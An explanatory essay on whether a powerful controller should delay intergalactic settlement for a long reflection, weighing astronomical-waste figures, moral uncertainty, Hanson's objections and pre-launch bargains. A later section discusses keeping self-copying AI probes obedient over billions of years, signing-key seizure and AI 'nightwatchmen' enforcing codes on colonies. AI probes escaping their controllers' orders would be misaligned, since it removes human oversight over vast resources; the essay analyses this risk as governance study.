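# Does the small cost of delaying cosmic expansion give a powerful controller reason to wait?

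## What would be delayed, and what the delay would be for

Space settlement on the largest scale would mean sending spacecraft to other stars, and then to other galaxies, and using the matter and energy there to support new civilizations. Nobody can do this yet, but philosophers and futurists have argued for more than two decades about how soon it should begin once it becomes possible. Waiting loses resources that settlers could have used, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and the expansion of space steadily carries distant galaxies out of reach. The usual name for the value lost this way, astronomical waste, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). But a few centuries of waiting would lose very little compared with what would remain, and some writers conclude that whoever had the power to decide should stop and think first.

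The decision would fall to a controller, meaning a person, group or AI system with enough secure power to decide what becomes of humanity's long-run resources. The power must be secure because a ruler who expects a coup or a rival's launch next year has reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with cosmology. No controller exists today, but one might appear fairly soon if AI begins to speed up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Hard-to-reverse decisions would then arrive in quick succession, and the paper counts races to grab offworld resources among them.

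MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adds that capabilities could grow so fast in such a period that a country or coalition with a small lead would soon have a decisive one. Intergalactic launches might follow surprisingly quickly. MacAskill estimates that the Sun probably emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft would carry an AI system and tiny robots able to build an industrial base on arrival. Nobody can yet collect sunlight on anything like that scale, so the estimate shows only that a lack of available solar energy need not prevent the launches.

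### Why settlement might be irreversible

The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in a cluster called the Local Group, but everything outside the group is getting farther away, and for a distant enough galaxy the gap grows too fast for even light to cross. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that something leaving Earth now at or near light speed could ever reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls the region reachable at light speed the "affectable universe". Ord puts its edge at 16.5 billion light years from Earth and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the acceleration continues.

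A ship that travels more than halfway to that edge can never return, even at the speed of light, and no signal it sends from there can reach Earth. A sphere with half the radius has one-eighth of the volume, so about seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies lie past the halfway mark. Settlers there could still receive orders that left Earth soon enough after the ship, and the probes that Forethought describes would build radio telescopes to receive them. But no reply could reach Earth, so nobody on Earth would ever learn whether the settlers had obeyed.

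For star systems nearer to home, the obstacle would be military. MacAskill suggests in the Forethought essay that star systems may prove much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever took them first could keep them indefinitely, and the rule for allocating them would matter a great deal. A "finders keepers" rule would permanently favor the groups with the most power at the time of launch, while an auction would permanently favor the richest. Trades and gifts might later move some systems between owners, but the initial allocation would still influence the final one. All of this depends on defense being easier than conquest, and nobody has evidence about how interstellar war would go.

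"Lock-in" is the general term for a decision or state of affairs that later actors cannot reverse. This definition is imprecise, because a regime that could change its laws but never does has, for practical purposes, locked them in. MacAskill therefore prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world becomes locked in at the moment when its long-run form, until then seriously uncertain, narrows to a much smaller set of realistic possibilities. The first wave of settlement could be such a moment on either definition.

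### The long reflection

Supporters of delay want time for a long reflection, a period of careful thought about values before irreversible decisions about the long-run future. In Ord's proposal, it would begin once humanity had made itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, and end before anyone began transforming the cosmos.

Suggested lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to millions of years. The *Long reflection* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), reports that Ord suggested "centuries (or more)", Hilary Greaves and colleagues at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute perhaps tens of thousands of years, the writer Wei Dai thousands or millions, and MacAskill perhaps a million. The institute gave "whether to attempt spreading to the stars" as its example of a decision that might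 warrant so long a pause, in a passage reprinted in the forum post *Quotes about the long reflection*.

AI might shorten the wait by doing in a few years the thinking that would take people a thousand. A controller could then have most of the benefit with much less delay. Some writers call this compressed version a "deep reflection". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends it in *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), largely by pointing to past mistakes. Settlers might have carried slavery across the galaxy if they had left a few hundred years ago, and might carry factory farming if they left today.

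Some errors would be harder to see. If pleasure is what makes a life go well, but the settlers build a civilization that is superb at satisfying desires, then on the blogger's account they would miss nearly all the value they could have achieved. They could also choose the wrong theory of how to rank populations. One theory adds up everyone's welfare, while another counts only welfare above some threshold and subtracts for lives below it. A galaxy packed with barely happy minds could be close to ideal on the first theory and a catastrophe on the second.

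The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, called such a pause "spectacularly bad". The post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that it would allow some kinds of social experiment but forbid settling space. The EA Forum entry raises a more structural objection, that making humanity safe would itself require large, irreversible choices about space, global government and the enhancement of human minds, which the reflection is supposed to inform. If that is right, the stage of making humanity safe cannot be cleanly separated from the stage of reflection.

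### How many lives a delay would cost

Bostrom tried to put a lower bound on how much would be lost by waiting. The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster is a small part of the reachable universe, but another civilization would be more likely to reach parts of a larger region first.

The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Around each one, a civilization with advanced nanotechnology could build a planet-sized computer that draws on the star's energy and performs about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain, on a typical estimate, performs 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating convincing surroundings for a mind would add little to this. Multiplying and dividing gives the number of minds that could run at once:

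10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds

If a life lasts about a century, every century without those computers means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is around 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Those lives would all run on computers, and anyone who doubts that a simulated mind could have experiences will reject the figure, so Bostrom also offers a version with biological people. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ lives. Both versions assume that the lives would be worth living. The two results differ by a factor of 10¹⁶, so neither can serve as a measurement, and Bostrom asks the reader to accept only that the numbers are huge. He had already set aside a larger estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives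 a century, because it required settlers to use energy that no known technology could capture.

### Absolute and relative loss

These are all absolute losses, meaning the amount that a delay removes. The relative loss, or the share of all reachable resources that a delay removes, is tiny. Suppose the supercluster could support its 10³⁸ lives a century for ten billion years, which is a hundred million centuries. A delay of one century would then lose one hundred-millionth of the total 10⁴⁶ lives. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts three whole galaxies out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable volume.

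Both ways of counting are valid, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, holds that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". The relative loss matters because waiting might improve the future that remains. A couple who pay a surveyor $500 before buying a $500,000 house spend a thousandth of its price. They do well if the survey improves the purchase by more than a thousandth, however much they would have liked to keep the $500. A long reflection would work like the survey, because any improvement it made would apply to everything that was left. Bostrom reasons similarly when he concludes that safety matters more than speed.

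The dispute is about which of the two measures matters, and to whom. The comparison supports waiting only if the controller expects to gain from it and cares about everything at stake. A controller who expects to learn nothing from a century of thought would lose about 300 galaxies for nothing. One who expects to die in thirty years and cares about nothing after that may find both the loss and the gain irrelevant.

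### What the controller values

An impartial maximizer wants as much total value as possible, whoever enjoys it and whenever it occurs. A donor thinks this way if they send money to whichever hospital will do the most good with it, whether the patients are neighbours, foreigners or not yet born. Someone can hold this view without believing that pleasure is the only good. Bostrom points out that people who value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty should also regret astronomical waste, provided they don't count a person's welfare for less because many other people are happy too or because it comes later. He allows that even these conditions can be relaxed somewhat.

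On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so creating extra happy people does not add to the good. If a couple is deciding whether to have a child, an impartial maximizer would count the child's future happiness as a reason to have it, while on the person-affecting view that happiness gives them no such reason, and they should consider their own lives and those of others already around. Almost all of Bostrom's 10²⁹ lives a second belong to people in that child's position. Few people in the far future count as people who "will exist anyway", because any decision with large effects on the future changes which sperm meets which egg, and so who is born.

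How much a controller gains from having more resources is a separate question. Its aims are linear in resources if twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. A charity that buys mosquito nets at a fixed price has roughly linear aims, because doubling its budget protects about twice as many families. Other aims have diminishing returns, meaning that each addition is worth less than the last. Someone who benefits greatly from a first winter coat gains almost nothing from a fifth. Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money.

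In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill write that selfish wants usually run into diminishing returns sooner than altruistic ones, but they see nothing incoherent in a selfish person having linear aims. Somebody might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want more and more galaxies the way a collector wants more coins. Whether the controller's aims are linear affects both sides of the calculation. A controller with steeply diminishing returns would place almost no value on the galaxies that a delay forfeits, and almost none on a better use of the billions that remain.

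These differences produce three positions. The first is that an impartial maximizer in secure control would wait, because even a slight improvement in how the cosmos is used would outweigh the loss from centuries of delay. The second is that impartial aims favour expanding early, because waiting is also dangerous and people can keep reflecting after the ships have left. The third is that the argument for waiting is valid but would not motivate the controllers we are likely to get, whose aims may be personal, near-term or limited to their own lifetimes.

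## The case that an impartial maximizer would wait

The case for waiting began as an argument about safety. Bostrom (2003) compared the loss from settling the cosmos late with the loss from never settling it, and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He defines an existential risk as a threat that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential.

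Let T be the number of years for which cosmic resources stay usable, and P the chance that a civilization survives to use them. The expected years of use are P × T, and a delay of D years reduces them to P × (T − D). Galaxies last for billions of years, so one billion is a cautious value for T. Raising P from 99% to 100% adds 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years of expected use, which justifies any shorter delay. The same one-point gain justifies a longer delay if survival is less likely to begin with. Going from 50% to 51% raises the expected use by a fiftieth, which would justify a delay of almost 20 million years. But if the resources lasted only a million years, going from 99% to 100% would justify a delay of only 10,000 years.

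Bostrom was writing about whether to speed up technology, and he assumed that people could realistically shift the date of settlement by years or decades. A controller with ships ready and no pressure to launch them faces a different choice. Still, his definition of existential risk is broad enough to cover this case. A civilization that filled every reachable galaxy with something nearly worthless would have ruined its potential even if no one died, so a pause that made this outcome less likely would count as a safety measure.

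### The argument step by step

At its strongest, the argument for waiting runs as follows.

1. The controller can settle space now or later, and nobody will take the choice away in the meantime.
2. It is an impartial maximizer.
3. A year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of reach, and costs the controller roughly the same share of the value it could achieve.
4. The controller does not yet know the best way to travel or the best use for the resources, and its first launches will fix much of this for good.
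5. Thought and research before launch would, on average, improve on its present plans, by a larger proportion than the delay and the dangers of waiting would take away.
6. It could not get the same improvement by launching now and thinking later.

Therefore the controller should wait, and should go on waiting until it expects another year to cost more than it adds.

Only premise 3 comes from physics. The other premises concern the controller's aims and situation, and most of the disagreement is over premises 5 and 6. Premise 4 makes the choice lopsided, because a controller that waits a century can still launch, but one that launches cannot recall most of its ships. In *How to make the future better* (2025), MacAskill similarly suggests that governments delay widespread settlement and resource extraction to keep options open. A treaty might ban the ownership of some kinds or quantities of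 space resources, or require many countries to approve a claim.

### How little a delay has to buy

Ord turns the yearly loss into a set of break-even tests. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. It would also be worthwhile if going more slowly raised the chance of reaching the launch date by that proportion, or if the extra year improved what the civilization did in each galaxy by as much. Any one of these would be enough, because the expected value of settlement is roughly a product:

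expected value = galaxies reached × chance of success × value achieved per galaxy

A small proportional loss in one term can be offset by an equal proportional gain in another. Longer delays need larger improvements, but the improvements needed are still small. A century of waiting has to improve the outcome by one part in 50 million, and 10,000 years by one part in 500,000. The million years that MacAskill once suggested for the long reflection would lose one part in 5,000, or 0.02%. That delay would be worthwhile if it raised the controller's chance of success from 90% to 90.02%.

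No experiment could detect an improvement of one part in 5 billion, so the controller would have to judge whether waiting helps on balance. If a year of waiting instead lowered the chance of success by one part in 5 billion, perhaps because of a small yearly risk of war, the loss from the delay would double. Ord's figures imply that a very small improvement would justify waiting, but they don't establish whether waiting would bring one.

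### Going late but fast

Speed is the easiest improvement on Ord's list to calculate. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who studied how a civilization might send probes to every reachable galaxy, favor leaving late and traveling fast. An early start saves a fixed number of years, but the time saved by extra speed grows with the distance traveled, and a journey may last billions of years.

Reachable volume also grows with the cube of a craft's speed, because a craft that keeps up a steady fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of the distance light can reach, and a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius. At 10% of light speed, Ord notes, a civilization could reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at full light speed. A small percentage increase in speed adds about three times that percentage in volume, so spacecraft that are 0.1% faster reach about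 0.3% more. If developing them took a million years, the civilization would lose 0.02% of the volume by waiting and gain fifteen times as much from the extra speed. Ord's speed test is therefore stricter than it needs to be, and a speed increase of one part in 15 billion would make up for a year's delay.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reaches a similar result by asking when a later ship would overtake an earlier one. Suppose that one ship leaves now at speed v₁, and another leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂. With distance L in light years and speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the later ship arrives first if

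L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of about one part in a billion is enough to justify waiting a year. Waiting is more attractive for slower ships, because they spend longer on the way. At half the speed of light, the same addition to speed would save four years.

Probes could probably be made a good deal faster, because the difficulty of stopping limits their speed. A probe that carries its own braking fuel must also accelerate that fuel at launch. Sandberg's formula implies that a probe traveling at half the speed of light must weigh about 100 times as much as its payload if it brakes with a fusion rocket, and more than 900,000 times as much with a fission rocket. Better route planning could help too, because intergalactic probes lose speed as space expands and could stop to accelerate again. Sandberg reports Armstrong's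 calculation that a probe launched once at half the speed of light could travel about 4 billion light years, while one that stopped every billion years could travel about 7.5 billion. The longer range encloses more than six times the volume.

This argument supports waiting only for a limited time, because no ship can exceed the speed of light and engineers will eventually come close to the best design that physics allows. If AI speeds up research as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, that might take years rather than millennia. It also doesn't rule out sending slow ships in the meantime, since faster ones could pass them, unless the slow ships would claim territory needed for the later ones. The case for waiting centuries after the engines are ready has to rest on premise 4's other unknown, which is what the resources are for.

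### Why better values could be worth so much

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), argues that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best that humanity could achieve. A controller that already knew the best use for 20 billion galaxies would gain little from more moral thought, but the essay's claim is a reason to think that nobody knows this and that a mistake would lose a great deal of value.

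The essay calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. It defines a future as having less than half that value if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and human extinction. This standard is demanding, and the essay acknowledges that it can seem bizarre to prefer such a gamble to a future that is wonderful in absolute terms.

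Moorhouse and MacAskill test the idea on what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. They are very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. War has ended, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably call this mostly great. But if value is linear in resources, even a society that made perfect use of the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value that was possible. The common-sense utopia, which has barely expanded beyond Earth, would achieve far less.

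Settling every galaxy would not be enough either. Most of the population might be digital minds, and a society that treated them as property might give them far worse lives than it could have. If it gave them all the vote instead, they could soon outnumber everyone else and take control, which would be a disaster on any view that prizes distinctively human values. A liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might also fill the galaxies with copies of one excellent life even if variety also mattered. In most of these cases the inhabitants could be content, so they would have no complaints to alert them to the mistake.

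One flaw can do so much damage because, on many moral views, the parts of a good future multiply instead of adding up. The essay gives an example with six scores between 0 and 1:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.02

The average score is 0.78, but a single failure reduces the product to about 0.02. In a slightly more general version, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is then 1/32, or about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9% of the others scores 0.48.

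If the multiplicative picture is right, a moral discovery that improves any one factor by 1% improves the whole product by 1%. On Ord's figures, that would make up for 50 million years of delay. A controller with a poor plan also has little to lose by thinking longer. Suppose that its present plan would achieve 3% of the best feasible value. A thousand years of thought has one chance in a thousand of finding a plan that achieves 50%, and an equal chance of leading the controller to adopt a plan worth nothing. The possible success adds 0.047 percentage points to the expected result, and the possible failure subtracts 0.003. The net gain is about 1.5% of the present plan's value, while the delay loses 0.00002%.

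This is a toy model with invented probabilities, and nobody knows how many factors there really are or whether they are independent. The comparison would also change if long reflection might lead to a future worse than extinction, such as one full of suffering, although hasty settlement could lead there too. The historical evidence is stronger, though less tidy. Conservatives, environmentalists, socialists, opponents of abortion and defenders of open borders can each point to something in the present world that they consider a moral catastrophe. They cannot all be right, but if any of them is, a rich and educated society can make an enormous moral mistake without most of its members noticing.

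### Views on which the target is wide

Some moral views make the best futures easier to reach. A view might cap value at a level that a flourishing solar system would nearly reach, so that the other galaxies would hardly matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such views are rarer than they seem.

If the ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole, it makes almost no practical difference. The universe is probably so large that humanity could change its total value only slightly, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is close to a straight line, so the controller would act as if its aims were linear.

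The ceiling might instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on whether the view counts good and bad things separately. If it does, good outcomes soon reach their limit, but bad ones still reduce the total. There are up to about 10²² stars in the reachable universe. If the view also treats goods and bads symmetrically and counts the common-sense utopia as mostly great, bad lives around just one of those stars could remove half the future's value. A controller with this view would care very little about losing distant galaxies and a great deal about avoiding a mistake in the ones it settled, so it would have an even stronger reason to wait than one with linear aims.

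A wide range of futures count as near-perfect only on a view that first subtracts the bads from the goods and then caps the total at a low level. The essay calls this combination hard to believe. It implies that if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by many more galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

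The essay leaves open the possibility that humanity will hit the target. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People might come to agree on what is good, or those who care about it might trade with those who don't. So a narrow target gives a controller reason to aim carefully, but whether it must finish aiming before the first launch is a separate question, covered by premise 6.

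### The conditions

The argument works only if the controller has almost no pure time preference, the tendency to value something less merely because it comes later. Bostrom's case against waste can survive some discounting, but the case for waiting is more sensitive to it. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a future that starts a century late keeps only 37% of its value. Even at a rate of one in a million a year, each year of delay would lose 5,000 times as much value through discounting as through the physical loss.

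A yearly risk of disaster has the same effect, so the waiting period has to be very safe as well. In Bostrom's comparison, a pause that added one percentage point of existential risk would be as bad as 10 million years of delay. This counts only the risk that waiting adds beyond what the controller would face by launching. Secure control matters because a rival would add to that risk.

The argument usually assumes roughly linear aims, though the view that counts bads separately shows that they are not strictly necessary. The controller must, however, be uncertain about its values. If it were certain, it could still wait for better engines, but it would gain nothing from moral reflection. It must also be willing to act on what it learns. Moorhouse and MacAskill include among their list of errors that the first generation with enough power might lock in the values it already had.

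Someone can have this doubt without believing in objective moral truth. *For A Deep Reflection* compares the decision to making the universe as beautiful as possible, which would take careful thought even if beauty were subjective. Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments also still apply if values are subjective. Someone who rejects objective values can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection, and worry about falling short of those.

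The argument also requires that reflection come before expansion. If settlers could revise their plans as easily after arrival as the controller could before launch, the controller could expand immediately and get nearly all the benefit of reflection without losing galaxies to delay. Premise 6 is most plausible for decisions about who owns distant resources, or what values the first probes carry to places from which they can never report back.

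Even if all these conditions hold and delay would lose little, the controller has reason to wait only if it expects to gain something by waiting. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that more reflection should improve the decision. People are unlikely to reflect by exactly the right amount already, so anyone who denies that more would help should favor reflecting less than we do now. One reader replied that each untested step in a chain of reasoning might be wrong, so a long deliberation without contact with the world could end further from the truth than it began.

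The blogger's argument is persuasive for the first years of a pause, when the controller would be choosing between a hurried decision and a careful one, but weaker for the thousandth year. By then the controller would presumably have eliminated the obvious mistakes, and no society has deliberated long enough to show whether another century of thought would still help.

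## The impartial case for expanding early

An impartial maximizer who accepts Ord's figures can still want ships to leave as soon as they are ready, most directly because even a small share of an enormous future contains an enormous number of lives. A century of delay would put about 300 galaxies out of reach, and any one of them might have supported more people than have ever lived on Earth.

The trouble with this argument is that the gains from waiting are just as large in absolute terms. Let V be the value of everything the controller could achieve by leaving now. If a delay loses a fraction ℓ of it but improves what remains by a fraction g, the result is

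V × (1 − ℓ) × (1 + g)

This is greater than V whenever g is greater than ℓ/(1 − ℓ), which is approximately ℓ when ℓ is tiny. V cancels out, so the answer would be the same if the future held a thousand times as many people. If a century of thought improved the use of 20 billion galaxies by one part in a million, it would add as much value as 20,000 more galaxies. Anyone who counts the lives in the 300 lost galaxies must also count this gain.

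The loss is nearly certain and the improvement is speculative, but an expected-value maximizer accounts for that by weighting each by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of the same improvement is still worth 2,000 galaxies. Defenders of waiting don't rely on very small chances of very large gains, which some people distrust, because they think careful thought would probably uncover large mistakes. The absolute loss is therefore a good objection only to a pause that isn't used for such thought.

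### Reflecting while expanding

A better objection is that the controller need not choose between reflection and expansion. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* favors moral reflection during expansion but opposes reflection that delays expansion by much. If both can happen at once, the controller gets the century of reflection without losing the 300 galaxies.

Expansion might even speed up the thinking, since more energy and matter would support more minds and experiments. That is a good reason to build around the Sun, and perhaps around a few nearby stars, but not to set out for other galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light years away, so researchers there could not report a result to Earth until at least 5 million years after launch.

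A more ambitious plan would have probes take possession of distant matter now and leave its use for later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers whether old civilizations are invisible to us because they are aestivating, the summer equivalent of hibernating. A given amount of energy supports more computation in a colder universe, so a civilization that wanted as much computation as possible might expand early, secure its raw materials and leave them alone until the far future, when they could support up to 10³⁰ times as much. A controller with that plan would have an immense amount of time to think after settlement.

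*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes the incentive to lie dormant. It concludes that a civilization with reversible computers, which avoid most of the energy needed to erase information, would have no such incentive until it had taken control of all accessible matter and fully exploited it. If that is right, a galaxy loses some of its value while it sits idle awaiting orders. But under both the hypothesis and the comment, the civilization takes control of the matter before it goes dormant, so neither gives it a reason to postpone the launch.

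### Settling first and deciding later

In outline, the plan would have each probe set up its base and receiver, send copies of itself onward, and stop. It would create no minds and found no societies. The controller would go on reflecting at home and eventually transmit its decision. The probes would check the message's cryptographic signature, so that they obeyed only the authority that had launched them, and then carry out the instructions.

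Messages would have plenty of time to arrive. A probe that travels at a fraction v of the speed of light needs L/v years to cover L light years, and a message needs only L. Ignoring the expansion of space, instructions get there before the probe if they leave within

L × (1/v − 1) years of the launch

At 99% of light speed, that allows about 25,000 years of reflection for a probe traveling to Andromeda and about 10 million years for one traveling a billion light years.

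Because the universe is expanding, a message that leaves too late will never reach the most distant targets. But probes at 99% of light speed can reach only about 97% of the volume that light can reach. At Ord's rate of loss, the volume that light can reach would take roughly 150 million years to shrink by 3%. Until then, a message from Earth could still reach every galaxy that the probes could.

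Keeping the probes obedient is much harder. They would have to keep accepting orders for millions or billions of years, through many generations of copying. Those past the halfway point could never report back, so the controller would need to be confident of them before launch. Whoever held the signing key would also command every settled galaxy, so anyone who seized it in a coup at home would control them all. The controller could guard against this by destroying the key, but then it could never send the instructions it had been working on.

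The probes' starting program could not be neutral either, because until further orders arrived, they would need rules about who owned what, how much fuel they could burn for extra speed, and what to do if they found life.

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026) illustrates how much would need to be settled in advance. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, to enforce a short code. The code would require colonists to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Within those limits, they could govern themselves as they liked. The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anything else in the colony and would stop any onward probe that lacked a copy of itself. It would accept changes to the code from legitimate authorities.

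Forethought acknowledges that installing the nightwatchmen would be a lock-in event. If the code were too broad and too hard to change, it could block moral progress, and if it were too narrow or too easy to change, dangerous colonies would find a way around it. Identical nightwatchmen might all share one fatal bug, while varied designs would avoid that but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought therefore accepts that launches might have to wait until people had reflected enough to choose the design and the rules. It advises against sending probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a colony that had already gone wrong might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent after it.

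How much one bad colony matters depends on whether it can harm the others. If it can't, a controller that loses a galaxy loses about one part in 20 billion of its resources. The worst case is something like vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy every particle in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a civilization with mature technology could trigger it on purpose. If one could, a single failure could ruin a large part of the controller's territory. A controller that settled 20 billion galaxies would have to keep the risk in each below one in 20 billion to expect fewer than one failure.

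Settling first weakens premise 6 of the case for waiting, the claim that the controller could not get the same improvement by launching now and thinking later. If obedient probes are possible, the controller can do most of the thinking about how to use the galaxies after launch. Before launch, it would have to answer a shorter list of questions about who may give the probes orders, what they may do in the meantime, and how to keep them obedient.

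But the small loss from delay is also a reason not to hurry through that list. Leaving aside rivals and disasters at home, launching a century sooner saves the controller only one part in 50 million of its resources. If hurrying adds even a one-in-50-million chance of losing control of the probes everywhere, waiting is better. No test could show that a new kind of AI would be that reliably obedient for a billion years. The case for settling first supports launching before deciding how to use the resources, but it gives little reason to launch before the probes are trustworthy.

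Sending slow probes in the meantime would let the controller change its mind, but it would gain very little because the faster probes would reach the same galaxies first.

### Hanson's objection to a halt

Another objection is that a long pause would require intrusive control over the people living through it. Hanson argues that most irreversible change comes from many small, local choices that happen to point the same way. Within a few decades, their combined effects become extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would require policing ordinary choices all over the world. That would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few unusual dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it could fairly be called world government.

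The pause would also change the values that people were supposed to be examining. They would grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever. Felix Stocker, a critic whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who had sustained a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Stocker also doubts that anyone could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum".

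In a passage that Hanson reproduces, Ord prefers the bare minimum of binding international rules to a world government, which he warns could turn totalitarian or lock in bad values. Hanson answers that minimal rules might contain a few specific threats but could not hold back change in general. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, and adds that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan.

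The case for waiting can still hold despite that concession, because it requires only a ban on interstellar launches, and medicine, art, family life and politics could all go on changing. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to allow more time to consider especially important actions. A few years of AI-assisted reflection before the first launch could fit that description, but a 10,000-year ban would not.

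Even a narrow ban would have to be complete, since one self-copying probe could start settling a galaxy. Enforcement would probably be easiest while everyone still lived close together. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that getting all of humanity to agree on a period of reflection could become far harder if different groups rush to settle beyond Earth with little governance.

A controller by definition already has the power to enforce a ban, so the worry about world government doesn't apply to it. But its pause might never end. If a century's halt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss would be 0.1% of the future, which is 50,000 times the physical loss from the same delay. A controller that expected moral thought to improve its plans by several percent should still wait, but the expected gain would no longer be overwhelmingly larger than the expected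 loss.

A fixed end date would help. If the pause lapsed unless a large majority voted to renew it, a small group could end it but could not prolong it. This would restrain a coalition better than it would restrain a single ruler, who could change the rule.

Stocker's point about the vacuum is an argument for social experiments, and the best place for those is near home. People learn a good deal about a way of life by trying it, but others can't learn from the experiment until they hear the results. Results from a new kind of society elsewhere in the solar system could reach Earth within hours, while results from Andromeda would take millions of years. The controller should therefore allow a great deal of social experiment during the pause, which it can do without sending anyone to another galaxy.

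### Agreements that depend on not knowing

Waiting to learn more can also destroy opportunities. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes the house. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that people could make similar bargains about the resources that advanced AI may open up, and that they would lose the chance if they waited.

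Suppose a coin toss will leave one of two parties with 100 units of resources and the other with 25. Both have diminishing returns and value any amount at its square root, so the toss is worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 to each. If they agree beforehand to split the total equally, each is sure of 62.5 units, worth about 7.9, and both are better off. Once the coin has landed, the winner has no selfish reason to hand over 37.5 of its 100 units.

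The gain can be much larger when the stakes are higher. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each side values every tenfold increase in its holdings equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal that gives each side 100 units would therefore match the gamble and leave a surplus of 9,800 units, or 98% of the total, for them to divide. The surplus falls to 60% when one side's chance of winning is 90%, and to less than 9% when it is 99%.

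New information shrinks the surplus on average, even though neither side can predict which side will benefit. If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will move them to 90–10 in either direction, the surplus will drop from 98% to 60%. Forethought shows that in this model the expected surplus never rises, whatever the starting odds, provided both sides update rationally on the same evidence.

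The surplus measures gains to parties with sharply diminishing returns. For them, losing it by waiting looks much worse than a physical loss of one part in 5 billion a year. But a party with linear aims values an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than a guaranteed half of the 10,000, so an impartial maximizer with linear aims gains nothing directly from the split. It might still favor the split for its effects. Forethought argues that a future shared between two powers would be more morally diverse than one under a single power and would leave more room for trade between value systems.

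Other bargains would give resources directly to the linear party. Suppose Annie and Bob will each receive 100 units if the total turns out to be large and 10 if it turns out to be small, with equal probability. Annie's aims are linear, while Bob cares about orders of magnitude. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is large and Annie will give Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 units to 66. For Bob, the value of the gamble rises from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5.

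People could also make trades that depend on the outcome of moral reflection. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. Ava and Ben each hold 50 units. They agree that Ben will give Ava all his units if the theory proves correct, and that Ava will give Ben 6 if it does not. This raises Ava's expected impact from 545 to about 1,040 and Ben's expected holding from 50 units to 50.4. The bargain would be impossible if a long reflection settled the question before they could agree to it.

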